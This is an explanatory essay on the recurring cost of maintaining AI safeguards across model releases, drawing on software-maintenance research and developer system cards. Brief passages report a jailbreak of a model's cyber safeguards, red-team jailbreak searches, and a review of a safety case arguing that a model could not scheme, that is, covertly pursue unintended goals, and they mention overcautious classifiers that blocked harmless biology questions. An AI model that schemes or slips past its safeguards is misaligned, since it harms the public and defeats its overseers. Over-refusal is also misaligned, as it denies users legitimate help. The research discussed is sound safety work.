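# Do AI safety techniques cost more to maintain with each new model?

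## What has to be kept working when a model is replaced

Developers of large AI models release new ones every few weeks or months. Each needs working safeguards at release, including the training, filters and tests that keep it from helping someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Developers can carry some of this work over from one model to the next, but they have to redo the rest. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after the 9 June launch notice for its predecessor, Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). According to the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) that accompanied the release, the new model kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, but Anthropic retuned the cybersecurity classifiers (separate models that read a conversation and decide whether to block it) and rebuilt part of the test suite.

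### How a model is made, and where its safeguards sit

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each attempt to improve later predictions. For Fable 5.1, the collection combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. A pretrained model can do a great deal, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that such a model has no built-in safety protocols and may fail to follow instructions.

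Post-training changes the same weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the answers they want, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training adjusts the weights to favor the kind they prefer. In a variant of this method, another AI compares the answers using written principles. Finally, to deploy the model, the developer loads the finished weights onto servers and adds ordinary software, standing instructions (the system prompt) and rules about who may use what.

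A model generation is a newly trained model that replaces or outranks an earlier one from the same developer. A point release such as 5 to 5.1 counts if the weights changed, because new weights mean new behaviour even if the code and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so together they count as one new generation.

Safeguards sit in three places, and the first is the model's weights. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. They can also add refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers can't transfer either safeguard to another model, because both exist only in the weights that training produced.

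Other safeguards sit outside the model's weights, and a lot can depend on them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their classifiers, access rules, and the rerouting of blocked requests to a less capable model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted organisations and has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Even a page of instructions has a measurable effect. When Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful prompts in seven languages without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses gave no help with the harm. With the system prompt from the company's consumer site, the figure was 99.53%. Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activations, also sit outside the weights, but each probe fits only one set of weights.

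The remaining place is testing before release. Developers use tests to find out what the model can do and whether the other safeguards work, then decide whether to release it and with which restrictions. The tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered seven areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. A model that refuses a question about viruses looks less capable than it is, so for several of the biological tests Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without the usual harmlessness safeguards. A developer has to produce a new helpful-only version for each generation.

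### Upkeep, and what falls outside it

Upkeep is the recurring work of keeping an existing safety technique effective on a new model, and is counted separately from the expense of building new techniques. How much upkeep a technique needs depends first on its carry-over, the fraction of its original building cost that the developer doesn't have to spend again for the next model. If a classifier cost $1 million to build and $300,000 to adapt to the next model, its carry-over is 70%.

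Even a technique that carries over completely takes some work to maintain, because it has to be re-validated. This means testing again that it still works, even if nobody has changed it. For example, rerunning the harmful-request test described above, which is part of Anthropic's standard set, revealed that the bare Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse than the bare Fable 5, which had scored 96.94%.

Software engineers have a close counterpart in regression testing, the selective retesting of a program after a change. *Software Maintenance*, a chapter of SWEBOK, the profession's standard guide, says the retesting is selective because repeating the full tests on a major piece of software takes significant time and money. This works because engineers can usually trace which parts of a program a change affects. Retraining a model may shift any of its behaviours, so developers cannot narrow the tests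 in this way. They reduce testing on other grounds. Anthropic says that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may leave out its most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Scope growth is new safety work needed because a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members set capability thresholds in advance and require further safeguards for any model that crosses one. Fable 5 required a good deal of new safety work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 was more capable still, but Anthropic judged that it stayed below the next biology threshold, so the company could reuse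 its existing biological safeguards.

### Four kinds of maintenance

The final draft of the current international standard for software maintenance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), includes data, documents and test software among the things to maintain, alongside program code. So a classifier's training data or a virology test fits its scheme.

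Corrective maintenance repairs discovered problems. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its cyber safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The repair was a newly trained classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access resumed on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one, so further work remained after the repair.

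Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its surroundings change. IEEE's *Software maintenance* gives operating-system upgrades and database migrations as typical examples. For a safety test, the surroundings include the model under test. Anthropic had to update the multimodal Virology Capabilities Test because the old version did not support newer models' settings for how long to reason before answering. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, but they reversed the order of the two models. The surroundings also include the law. Fable 5.1 marks its text with an invisible watermark because, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains, a European code of practice required one for models released after 2 August 2026.

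Perfective maintenance improves something that already works. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked nearly all biology questions, including those from people trying to understand a lab result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August fix. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, took comments from experts, produced matching training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered the safeguard about 85% less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that updates addressing customers' complaints may now be a necessary part of any release.

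Preventive maintenance removes hidden faults before they cause trouble in use. In AI safety, an example is searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Before Fable 5.1 was released, two outside firms sent it a total of more than 13,000 requests, looking for ways past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic also tests in-house to find and patch jailbreaks before others find them. A search that finds nothing also serves as re-validation. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* uses "preventive" differently, only for changes that make a program easier to maintain later.

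SWEBOK classes corrective and adaptive maintenance as reactive, and perfective and preventive maintenance as proactive. Developers choose when to do proactive work, so a developer short of people can put it off far more easily than reactive work.

Applying the scheme to models instead of programs raises two complications. The June repair and the August improvement both took place between releases, on a model whose weights stayed the same, so neither is strictly upkeep, which means fitting a technique to a new model. They still affect that work, because the results can carry over to the next model. The biological safeguards that Fable 5.1 shares with Fable 5 are the improved August version, which replaced the June launch version.

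The other complication is scope growth. The standards bodies recognise a fifth kind of maintenance, additive maintenance, which covers new functions. But they allow that some contexts leave it out of the definition, and that larger additions may amount to new development. Estimates of AI safety costs face the same ambiguity. An estimate that includes the new protections a more dangerous model needs will be higher than one that covers only existing protections, so two people can disagree about "maintenance costs" just because they define them differently. Listing scope growth as a separate item avoids this confusion.

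### Four meanings of "the cost grows"

People who say that safety is getting more expensive may mean any of four quantities. The cost per release is what a team has to spend before one new model can go out, and it affects how long safety work delays a launch. The cost per year is that amount multiplied by the number of releases, plus the cost of work between releases, such as the repair of June 2026. It determines how many specialists a developer has to employ. Safety upkeep as a share of all development spending is relevant to the worry that safety crowds out other work, or the reverse. The cost per unit of use, such as a request, limits how far safeguards can raise the price that customers pay.

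Upkeep costs per release, per year, per request and as a share of development spending can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a developer spends $10 million on upkeep for each of two models in one year and $6 million for each of five models in the next. Its development budget grows from $100 million to $500 million, and its traffic from one billion requests to ten billion. Upkeep falls by 40% per release but rises by half per year, from $20 million to $30 million. It drops from 20% to 6% of development spending, and from 2 cents to 0.3 cents per request. The same pattern occurs whenever upkeep per release falls, the number of releases grows enough to raise total upkeep anyway, and development budgets and traffic grow faster than that total.

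Running a safeguard is an operating cost, separate from the upkeep that keeps it effective on the next model. This follows the maintenance standard, which does not cover the operation of software. A classifier that reads every request, for example, uses computing power each time, whether or not anyone is improving it. Customer prices don't separate operation from upkeep, or show how much of the price pays for safety at all. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's basic rates of $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) going in and $50 per million coming out, while Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for rereading text already processed.

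### The question and the evidence

For each technique, then, the questions are how much of the earlier work carries over to the next model, how much the developer has to redo, and in which of the four senses, if any, the recurring cost grows. Several kinds of evidence help answer them. Research on ordinary software has measured maintenance over decades, though in programs that people wrote line by line. Papers on individual safety techniques can show directly whether something built for one model works on another.

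The developers' own publications are the closest source on actual practice. Anthropic publishes a system card with every model and, on a separate schedule, risk reports that cover all its models together, so the cards better show what changed between releases. They need to be read with care, because developers write them about their own products and revise their tests over time. When Anthropic runs an older model through a revised test, the score can differ from the one in that model's own card, so comparisons are safest between figures from the same card.

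Direct evidence is scarcest on money and labour. The Fable 5.1 card reports that Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that attacked the cyber safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours doing so. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and for those readers mostly have to infer the effort from descriptions of what staff changed, replaced or reran.

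## What software research found about the cost of maintenance

Ordinary software has a much longer record of maintenance than AI safeguards. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) cite estimates that maintenance and further development account for 50 to 90% of a program's total cost. That overall share suggests upkeep is expensive, but it doesn't show whether the twentieth release costs more to maintain than the second.

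The best-known attempt at an answer began with Meir Lehman's 1968 study of how IBM's programmers worked, according to his *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reports that IBM took little notice of the study. But Lehman used the data on OS/360, an operating system for the company's mainframe computers, to propose three "laws of software evolution" in 1974, and by 1996 he had expanded the list to eight.

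### Programs that never stay finished

Lehman later restricted his laws to E-type (for "evolutionary") programs, which solve a problem or do a job in the real world. A payroll program is E-type, and a change in tax law can make it wrong. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, contrast these with S-type programs, which only have to satisfy a fixed formal specification. A routine that sorts a list of numbers is S-type, and it stays correct once somebody has proved it correct.

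E-type programs are fragile because they rest on assumptions. The real world has endless details, so programmers have to leave almost all of them out of a program. Each time they omit one, they assume it won't matter. They rarely write these assumptions down, so later programmers may learn of one only when it fails.

By this definition, the safeguards on an AI model are E-type too. Nobody has a formal specification of a harmless answer, so nobody can prove a classifier correct. Whether the classifier works depends on what users ask, what attackers try and what the model it protects can do.

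### The eight laws

Under the law of continuing change, an E-type program becomes progressively less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. This happens because the mismatch between the program and its surroundings grows, not because the code wears out. The program adds to the mismatch, since installing new software changes how people work.

Lehman gave the similar-sounding law of continuing growth a separate cause. Adaptation corrects assumptions that have stopped being true, while growth adds what the designers knowingly or unknowingly left out, usually for lack of money or time. Users have to do the missing steps by hand, get annoyed, and ask for the program to do them. The distinction resembles the one between upkeep and scope growth in AI safety, except that Lehman's pressure to add things comes from users and marketing staff.

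According to the law of declining quality, an E-type program will seem to get worse unless its maintainers rigorously adapt it. This can happen even if the code doesn't change. Outdated assumptions accumulate in the program with unpredictable effects, so a system that has behaved well for years may suddenly misbehave. Users also become more demanding as they gain experience and as competing products appear.

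The law of increasing complexity is the most directly relevant to cost. An E-type program grows more complex as people change it, unless someone works to hold its complexity steady or reduce it.

The remaining four laws concern the pace of work. Lehman thought that an organisation's checks and balances keep a program's growth near a steady trend (self regulation), that the average amount of work on it stays about constant over its life (conservation of organisational stability), and that releases can't keep getting bigger, because everyone involved has to learn what changed (conservation of familiarity). He attributed these patterns to feedback among programmers, managers and users, the subject of the eighth law.

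Lehman and Ramil turned the idea of a natural pace into a rule for planning releases. Suppose a program has grown by an average of 100 modules (separate units of code) per release over its last five or so releases, with a standard deviation of 20. A release that adds 100 modules or fewer is safe. One that adds between 100 and 140 (the average plus two standard deviations) is risky and may run late. If a release adds close to 140 or more, the developer should expect serious problems and a recovery release devoted to repairs.

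### Why one change makes the next one dearer

Lehman attributed rising complexity to changes made on top of earlier changes. Each change meets a new need but also adds links between parts of the program that the original design kept apart. As the program ages, a typical change has less in common with the original structure, and the people who designed that structure may have left.

Lehman and Ramil give a rough estimate that the number of possible connections among a program's parts grows with the square of the number of parts. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 200 parts has 19,900. Doubling the number of parts therefore roughly quadruples the places where a new part might clash with an old one, and the work of checking tends to grow with them.

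Developers can counter growing complexity by deleting dead code, restructuring the program and updating its documentation. Lehman called this work "anti-regressive", as opposed to the "progressive" work of adding features. If managers skip it, complexity grows and every later change takes longer. But the work leaves fewer hours for new features, and users notice little immediate benefit. With a limited staff, the system grows more slowly either way. Lehman and Ramil recommend alternating between releases that mainly add functions and releases that mainly clean up.

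Władysław Turski, a computer scientist in Warsaw who worked with Lehman, put the slowdown into a formula known as the inverse-square model:

S(i+1) = S(i) + E / S(i)²

S(i) is the number of modules at release *i*, and E is the effort that goes into each release, which the model treats as constant. If a program has 1,000 modules and E is 100 million, the next release adds 100,000,000 / 1,000², or 100 modules. The program then has 1,100 modules, so the same effort adds only about 83 in the following release and about 71 in the one after that.

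Dividing the effort by the number of modules gained gives the effort needed to add one module, which is S(i)² units. That is 1 million units in a program of 1,000 modules and 4 million in a program of 2,000. In the example, the program takes about 23 releases to double in size and then about 186 more to double again.

Turski tested the model on a banking system from the software company Logica. The system had about a hundred user sites and more than twenty releases. The formula closely matched the system's actual size. It also worked well when E was estimated from the earlier releases alone, which Lehman took as a sign that the system's growth path had settled early.

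The fit is weaker evidence about cost than it looks, because Turski had no record of hours worked. He calculated E from the sizes of the releases, in arbitrary units. The Logica data therefore show that growth slowed in a regular way, but not that a fixed amount of labour produced less and less growth.

### Testing the laws on open-source programs

Lehman depended on whatever figures companies would give him. With open-source software, anyone could later download every release of a program and measure it. Neamtiu and colleagues did this for nine long-lived programs written in C, including the Bash command shell, the OpenSSH server and the SQLite database. They covered 705 releases and a combined 108 years of evolution. They derived one or more measurable predictions from each law and tested them statistically against the data.

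Only continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs, and the programs grew by very different amounts. Samba, which lets Unix machines share files with Windows, grew from 5,514 lines of code to more than a million in about fifteen years. The routing program Quagga grew from 41,623 lines to 47,511 in five years.

Whether complexity grew depended on how it was measured. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure, counts the separate paths through a piece of code, so every "if" adds to it. Coupling counts the links between modules. Both totals rose in all nine programs, as expected in programs that were getting bigger. But when Neamtiu and colleagues divided coupling by the number of possible pairs of modules, it fell in eight of the nine. In those eight, links grew more slowly than the square of the number of modules. That rules out the worst case for these programs, although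 the average module could still have more links than before.

Quality did not decline on any of the researchers' measures, and known defects per line of code fell in all nine programs. But the researchers had picked programs still under active maintenance, and Lehman's law predicts decline only where maintenance is lacking, so abandoned programs might have given a different result.

The number of changes per day was not constant either, and the rates of change and growth did not fall as the programs aged. Neamtiu and colleagues took this as a sign that bigger programs were taking more work, which open-source projects could supply because their teams tended to grow. The amount of work matters more for the yearly cost than the average complexity of the code does.

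The inverse-square model implies that a program's size should grow roughly with the cube root of its release number, and this fitted all nine programs. It also implies a particular slowdown over time, but only two programs matched that when the researchers used calendar time and counted modules. Both results can be true because a project that starts to release more often adds less new code in each release, even if its programmers add just as much every month.

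*Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016) ran similar tests on 30 projects in PHP, a language for building websites. Cyclomatic complexity per line of code showed a clear trend in 18 projects. It fell in 12 of these, including WordPress, Drupal and phpMyAdmin, and rose in the other six. This is evidence against the idea that complexity inevitably increases, but it doesn't prove that the old code got easier to change, because adding a lot of simple code can lower the average while the difficult parts stay just as difficult.

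The two studies compare as follows:

| Law | Nine C programs (Neamtiu and colleagues) | 30 PHP projects (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Held for all | Held |
| Increasing complexity | Depended on the measure | Did not hold |
| Self regulation | Failed for one program on each measure | Held, without statistical significance |
| Conservation of organisational stability | Did not hold | Held, without statistical significance |
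| Conservation of familiarity | Did not hold | Held, without statistical significance |
| Continuing growth | Held for all | Held |
| Declining quality | Did not hold | Inconclusive |
| Feedback system (as the inverse-square model) | Size fitted, growth rate mostly did not | Growth rate mostly did not fit |

### Linux, and the importance of design

The most famous exception is the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions released between 1994 and the start of 2000. They had expected the kernel's growth to slow as it got larger, especially since volunteers around the world were contributing to it with little central planning, but its growth sped up. By the formula they fitted to its development versions, Linux was gaining about 250 lines of code a day at version 1.0, and 2,000 days later it was gaining nearly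 1,100.

They explained this by the kind of code that Linux was gaining. More than half of it was device drivers, each of which lets the kernel operate a particular piece of hardware. A driver for one network card hardly affects the driver for another, so contributors could add hundreds without creating many of the cross-links that Lehman worried about. Much of the rest was parallel code for different processors. Any one working copy of the kernel was likely to include only 15 to 50% of the source files.

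Godfrey and Tu also mention the programming language Perl, whose maintainers had begun a massive redesign because they found its core almost unmaintainable. One maintainer said that newcomers had to learn the core's obscure workings before they could make significant changes without breaking more than they added. Perl was open source too, so openness alone doesn't explain how Linux avoided the same problem.

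*The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, by Israeli and Feitelson, extended the record to 810 versions over 14 years. Growth was no longer accelerating and had looked roughly linear since the 2.5 series. The average complexity of a function (a small named piece of code) had fallen, mostly because programmers had added many simple functions. But the number of very complex functions, those with a cyclomatic complexity of 50 or more, rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in version 2.6. Under a common classification, functions above 50 are untestable.

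One of these functions handled requests by going through a very long list of cases, and its complexity had reached almost 600. Programmers replaced the list with a table in which the code could look up the right response, and the function's complexity dropped to 6. Part of that drop comes from the measure, which counts cases in a list but not rows in a table. Israeli and Feitelson still consider the change a real simplification, because a table is arguably easier to understand and maintain.

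Linux also had more and more people working on it, including employees assigned by several companies. Israeli and Feitelson call the law of constant work "patently false" for Linux, taken at face value. The growing workforce makes it hard to draw conclusions about cost from the kernel. Good design probably helped it to keep growing, but so did extra labour, and we can't tell from the code alone how much each contributed.

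### Are they laws at all?

Herraiz and colleagues surveyed four decades of this research. The laws of continuing change and continuing growth held up in every study they compared. Many studies of open-source programs contradicted the law of increasing complexity, but the survey does not conclude that the remaining laws are false. It describes an older thesis that compared branches of the Unix operating system. Growth slowed in the commercial versions, as the laws predict, while the academic versions grew faster and faster. The thesis attributed the structural decay to commercial pressure.

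Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Lehman counted modules and plotted them against release numbers, while most later researchers counted lines of code and plotted them against dates. When Godfrey and Tu reported on Linux, Lehman and his colleagues called it an anomaly and objected that the measures weren't comparable. Herraiz and colleagues answer that the laws never specified any measures, and that studies of thousands of programs found counts of modules and lines of code comparable. Results can also differ within one research group, depending on the programs and measures it chooses. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou point out that Neamtiu's group confirmed increasing complexity in an earlier study of seven programs, but not in the expanded study of nine.

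Critics objected to the word "laws" from the beginning. They said that software changes because people decide to change it, so better training or management could alter the pattern at will. Lehman replied that the word fitted because people were involved. He argued that the patterns arise from organisations, markets and users, which programmers cannot control, so to them the patterns might as well be laws of nature. Lehman and Ramil compare the patterns to supply and demand, which also consist of human choices and still overcome the barriers people put up against them.

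Other critics complained that there was too little data for statistics. Lehman agreed that even his best case had only about twenty data points, but said he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically. He saw them as an emerging theory based on many kinds of evidence, and admitted that he had called them laws partly because of strong intuition.

These replies do not answer a harder objection from Israeli and Feitelson, that no observation of a program's code could refute the law of declining quality. They say the law of increasing complexity has the same flaw. It holds that complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it, so a rise fits the law and a fall can be attributed to such work. A proper test would have to record the hours spent on simplification and compare programs that received more of it with programs that received less. Neamtiu and colleagues had earlier found that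 programmers seldom set out to reduce complexity, and that most reductions were by-products of large redesigns.

Lehman's claim is still useful for budgeting. Developers either spend time reducing complexity or take longer to make changes later. The claim gives no estimate of how much either would cost.

### Shortcuts as debt

Research on technical debt tries to measure the cost of maintenance. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992 in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program for managing investments. He compared shipping first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development as long as the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. Otherwise, the team pays interest through the time it spends working around code that isn't quite right.

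The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to fix the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work the shortcut causes until it is fixed. For example, a team in a hurry might write a safety test that only works with the current model's output format. Making the test general would take 40 hours, which is the principal. Until somebody does that, adjusting the test takes 10 hours for each new model, which is the interest. Unlike a bank loan, this debt adds no interest while nobody touches the test, and it disappears if the team retires the test.

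Ariadi Nugroho, Joost Visser and Tobias Kuipers proposed a way to estimate interest for whole systems in *An Empirical Model of Technical Debt and Interest* (2011). They calculate yearly maintenance effort by multiplying the effort needed to rebuild a system from scratch by the share of its code that changes in a year, then dividing by a quality factor. This factor is based on a code rating from one to five stars and doubles with every two additional stars. If a system would take 100 person-months to rebuild and 15% of its code changes every year, maintenance takes about 10.6 person-months a year with a four-star rating and 21.2 with a two-star rating. The difference of 10.6 person-months is the yearly interest on the two-star system relative to the four-star one.

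In this model the interest grows in proportion to the system's size, even if the quality rating never drops. The estimate is based on measurements of the code and an assumed relationship between star ratings and maintenance speed, so its accuracy depends on that assumption. A manager who wanted the true figure would still have to compare the estimate with time sheets.

In *Estimating the Breaking Point for Technical Debt* (2015), Alexander Chatzigeorgiou, a co-author of the PHP study, and three colleagues estimate when a debt becomes a bad deal. They use a search program to look for a better design for an existing piece of software. The principal is the effort of changing the actual design into the better one, and the interest is the extra maintenance effort that the actual design causes in each version. The breaking point is the number of versions after which the accumulated interest exceeds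 the principal. If the interest is constant, this is the principal divided by the interest per version, so the hurried safety test above breaks even after four releases and is a net loss from the fifth. If the interest rises over time, the breaking point arrives sooner.

The break-even point depends on the number of releases, so cleaning up becomes worthwhile sooner for a developer that releases often. Four releases take four years at one a year, but only eight months at one every two months. This calculation assumes that the test stays in use that long. If the team expects to discard it after two models, the shortcut saves 20 hours.

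Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou found no sign that competition on the web led PHP projects to build up technical debt, though they had expected the pressure to release quickly to have that effect. They suspect that a productive language and reliable shared libraries explain the result, but they say they have no hard evidence for this. Safety researchers have since borrowed the metaphor for "AI safety debt", the cost of closing the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one its safety claims require.

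### When changing anything changes everything

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google extended the idea of technical debt to systems that learn from data in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argue that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus several of their own.

The most important of these is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a spam filter weighs the sender, wording and links in each email. If engineers change how it counts links and then retrain it, the weight it gives to the sender and wording may also shift, because no input is independent of the others. The same is true of training settings, the choice of training examples and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust.

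A programmer can add a driver for a new network card to Linux and be fairly confident that the other drivers still work. Because of entanglement, nobody can be that confident about a retrained model without testing it.

The Google paper describes two further problems that are relevant to safeguards. The first is the correction cascade, in which an engineer has a model that nearly does a job and trains a second, smaller model to correct its mistakes. This takes little time or effort, but the second model then depends on the exact mistakes of the first. Improving the first model can make the combined system worse, and with several layers of correction it may become hard to improve anything. The second problem is the fixed threshold. Engineers often choose by hand the score above which a system should act, such as the score at which it marks an email as spam. After retraining, the same score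 may mean something different, and somebody has to set the threshold again.

The paper suggests some remedies. Engineers can train separate models and combine their outputs, which limits how far a change to one model spreads unless the models' errors are closely related. They can also monitor predictions for unexpected shifts, and have the system learn its thresholds from a set of test examples so that retraining resets them. The paper draws on engineering experience and contains no measurements of cost, so it explains why upkeep for learned systems should be harder to contain, but not how much harder.

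### What to expect for safety upkeep

The safest prediction from this literature is that a safeguard will need repeated maintenance for as long as it is in use. The law of continuing change is the best supported of the laws, and the reason behind it applies especially strongly to AI because developers replace the model that the safeguard has to fit.

Software research does not support a fixed rate of growth in maintenance costs, which depend heavily on design. If a developer can test each of ten safeguards against a new model separately, re-validation takes ten sets of tests, and an eleventh safeguard adds one more. If the safeguards affect one another, the developer may also have to check up to 45 pairs, and an eleventh safeguard adds up to ten more. A developer should therefore be able to maintain more safeguards if they work like device drivers than if they share one set of weights.

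Simplification is the other influence, and for a model trained from scratch it has to happen in the material around the model, such as training examples, rules about what to block, test scripts and classifiers. OS/360 carried its old patches from release to release, but training a new model from scratch discards the patches in the old weights, along with their benefits. The surrounding material does accumulate, so Lehman's mechanism can operate there in full. A developer that keeps adding to it for each new model, and never merges or retires anything, should expect upkeep per release to rise.

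## How a new model creates safety work, and a formula for the bill

Training a new model from scratch discards the patches in the old one, but the training examples, test suites, written policies and filters around it survive the swap and can become tangled. (If the developer trains an existing model further, some of the old patches may survive too.)

Test suites are a good example. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, recommends that developers keep "regression packs", collections of tests made from past failures. Whenever someone finds a jailbreak or a tool malfunctions, the developer adds the case to the pack, and every later update has to pass it. The pack grows with each incident unless somebody removes old cases. Running a thousand extra tests may cost little, but if a new model fails forty of them, a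 person has to work out whether the model is at fault or the tests are out of date. Strict checks slow development, according to the survey, which suggests looser ones for assistants that can only read than for those with powerful tools.

Studies of machine-learning projects also report problems in the data, code and tests around the model more often than in the model's architecture. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 1,351 search results, and sorts the problems in them into 31 types of technical debt. Data debt was the most common, appearing in 45% of the studies. In the paper's example, a bank renames some fields in its transaction records without tracking the change, and its fraud detector misreads the new records and flags honest customers. Glue code, the improvised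 code that connects parts never meant to work together, appeared in 30% of the studies, and test debt, meaning missing or outdated tests, in 28%. A badly organised model architecture appeared in 15%.

These percentages are shares of papers, so they reflect what researchers write about, which may not be what costs the most. For example, only four of the 60 studies reported entanglement, although it is the reason nobody can trust a retrained model without testing it.

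None of the 31 types covers refusal training, jailbreaks or tests for dangerous abilities, partly because of how the papers were selected. Tukur and colleagues searched for papers about technical debt, found most of them at software-engineering venues, and required peer review, which excludes system cards. Many of their examples are fraud detectors, loan classifiers and recommendation systems. The review is decent evidence that debt builds up around learned models in general, but we can't use it to estimate how much builds up around the safeguards of the most advanced ones.

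### Where the work comes from

Changed weights create work even if nothing else about the product changes. The developer has to run refusal training again, refit any probes and repeat the tests. Companies that build on someone else's model have work to do too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, the scores of a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. Those results apply to the model and prompts used in the trial, so somebody has to measure again if OpenAI changes the model, which Lee and colleagues warn can happen without notice.

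New abilities can undermine a safety argument that used to work. In 2024, AISI, the British government's AI institute, wrote that existing models were too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of their abilities were enough to rule those harms out. Once a model is strong enough to cause such harms, the developer needs a different argument and new evidence.

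*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument depended on the model's lack of stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). But the paper points out that developers are actively trying to make their models stronger. Situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the company has a commercial reason to remove a weakness its argument relied on.

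A new feature can make an old one dangerous. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, give an example from a system they built to control rescue drones. Emergency workers asked to launch drones from a boat, but the existing "return to launch" command sent a drone back to the coordinates where it took off. If the boat had moved, the drone would land in the river. The team changed the command so that drones returned to a fixed spot on the bank. A model that behaves well as a chatbot may likewise need new tests once it can send email, because the old tests covered only its replies. A longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) also calls for new tests, because one-paragraph prompts give little evidence about how a model behaves two hundred pages into a conversation.

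Interface changes break things that used to work. Anthropic, for example, had to update a virology test for newer models' reasoning settings. The breakage is harder to notice when nobody knows that one system depends on another. Tukur and colleagues give the example of a marketing team that quietly reuses a model built to sort customer-support messages. When the model's owners change how it splits up text, the marketing reports go wrong without any error message. A safety team that uses a script to read a model's output could have the same problem.

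Attackers develop new methods between releases and can also try their old ones on each new model. A developer therefore has to test each model against the methods attackers use now, as well as those they used when it designed the safeguard.

Laws and policies change independently of model releases, so they can create work on models that a developer has stopped improving. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety duties for developers that sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, these developers must complete a full risk assessment before they release a model and before each update to its Model Report, the safety document they prepare for regulators. They must also keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the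 Code of Practice*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and older models have to comply by August 2027. Companies that use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk have separate continuing duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight (*Update Opacity*, 2026).

The Code allows some safety work to carry over from one model to the next. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe to an earlier one, or can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" also don't need a published summary. Evidence that a new model closely resembles an old one can therefore save a developer both legal and technical work.

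Even the text of a safety policy needs updating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example policy based on the third draft of the Code and had replaced it by August 2025. By November METR had written another version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which also drew on SB-53, a Californian law on frontier AI.

### Safety debt, from drones to AI models

Developers don't always do this work before a release. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called the unfinished work "safety debt". Their drone team worked in sprints, short development cycles that each produce a working release, and sometimes finished a feature before its protections. For example, the team wanted to fly up to 50 drones at once, at least three metres apart, but flying several drones turned out to be much easier than reliably preventing collisions. The team temporarily banned overlapping routes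 so that field tests could continue. The missing collision avoidance was safety debt, which Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser say a team must track from sprint to sprint.

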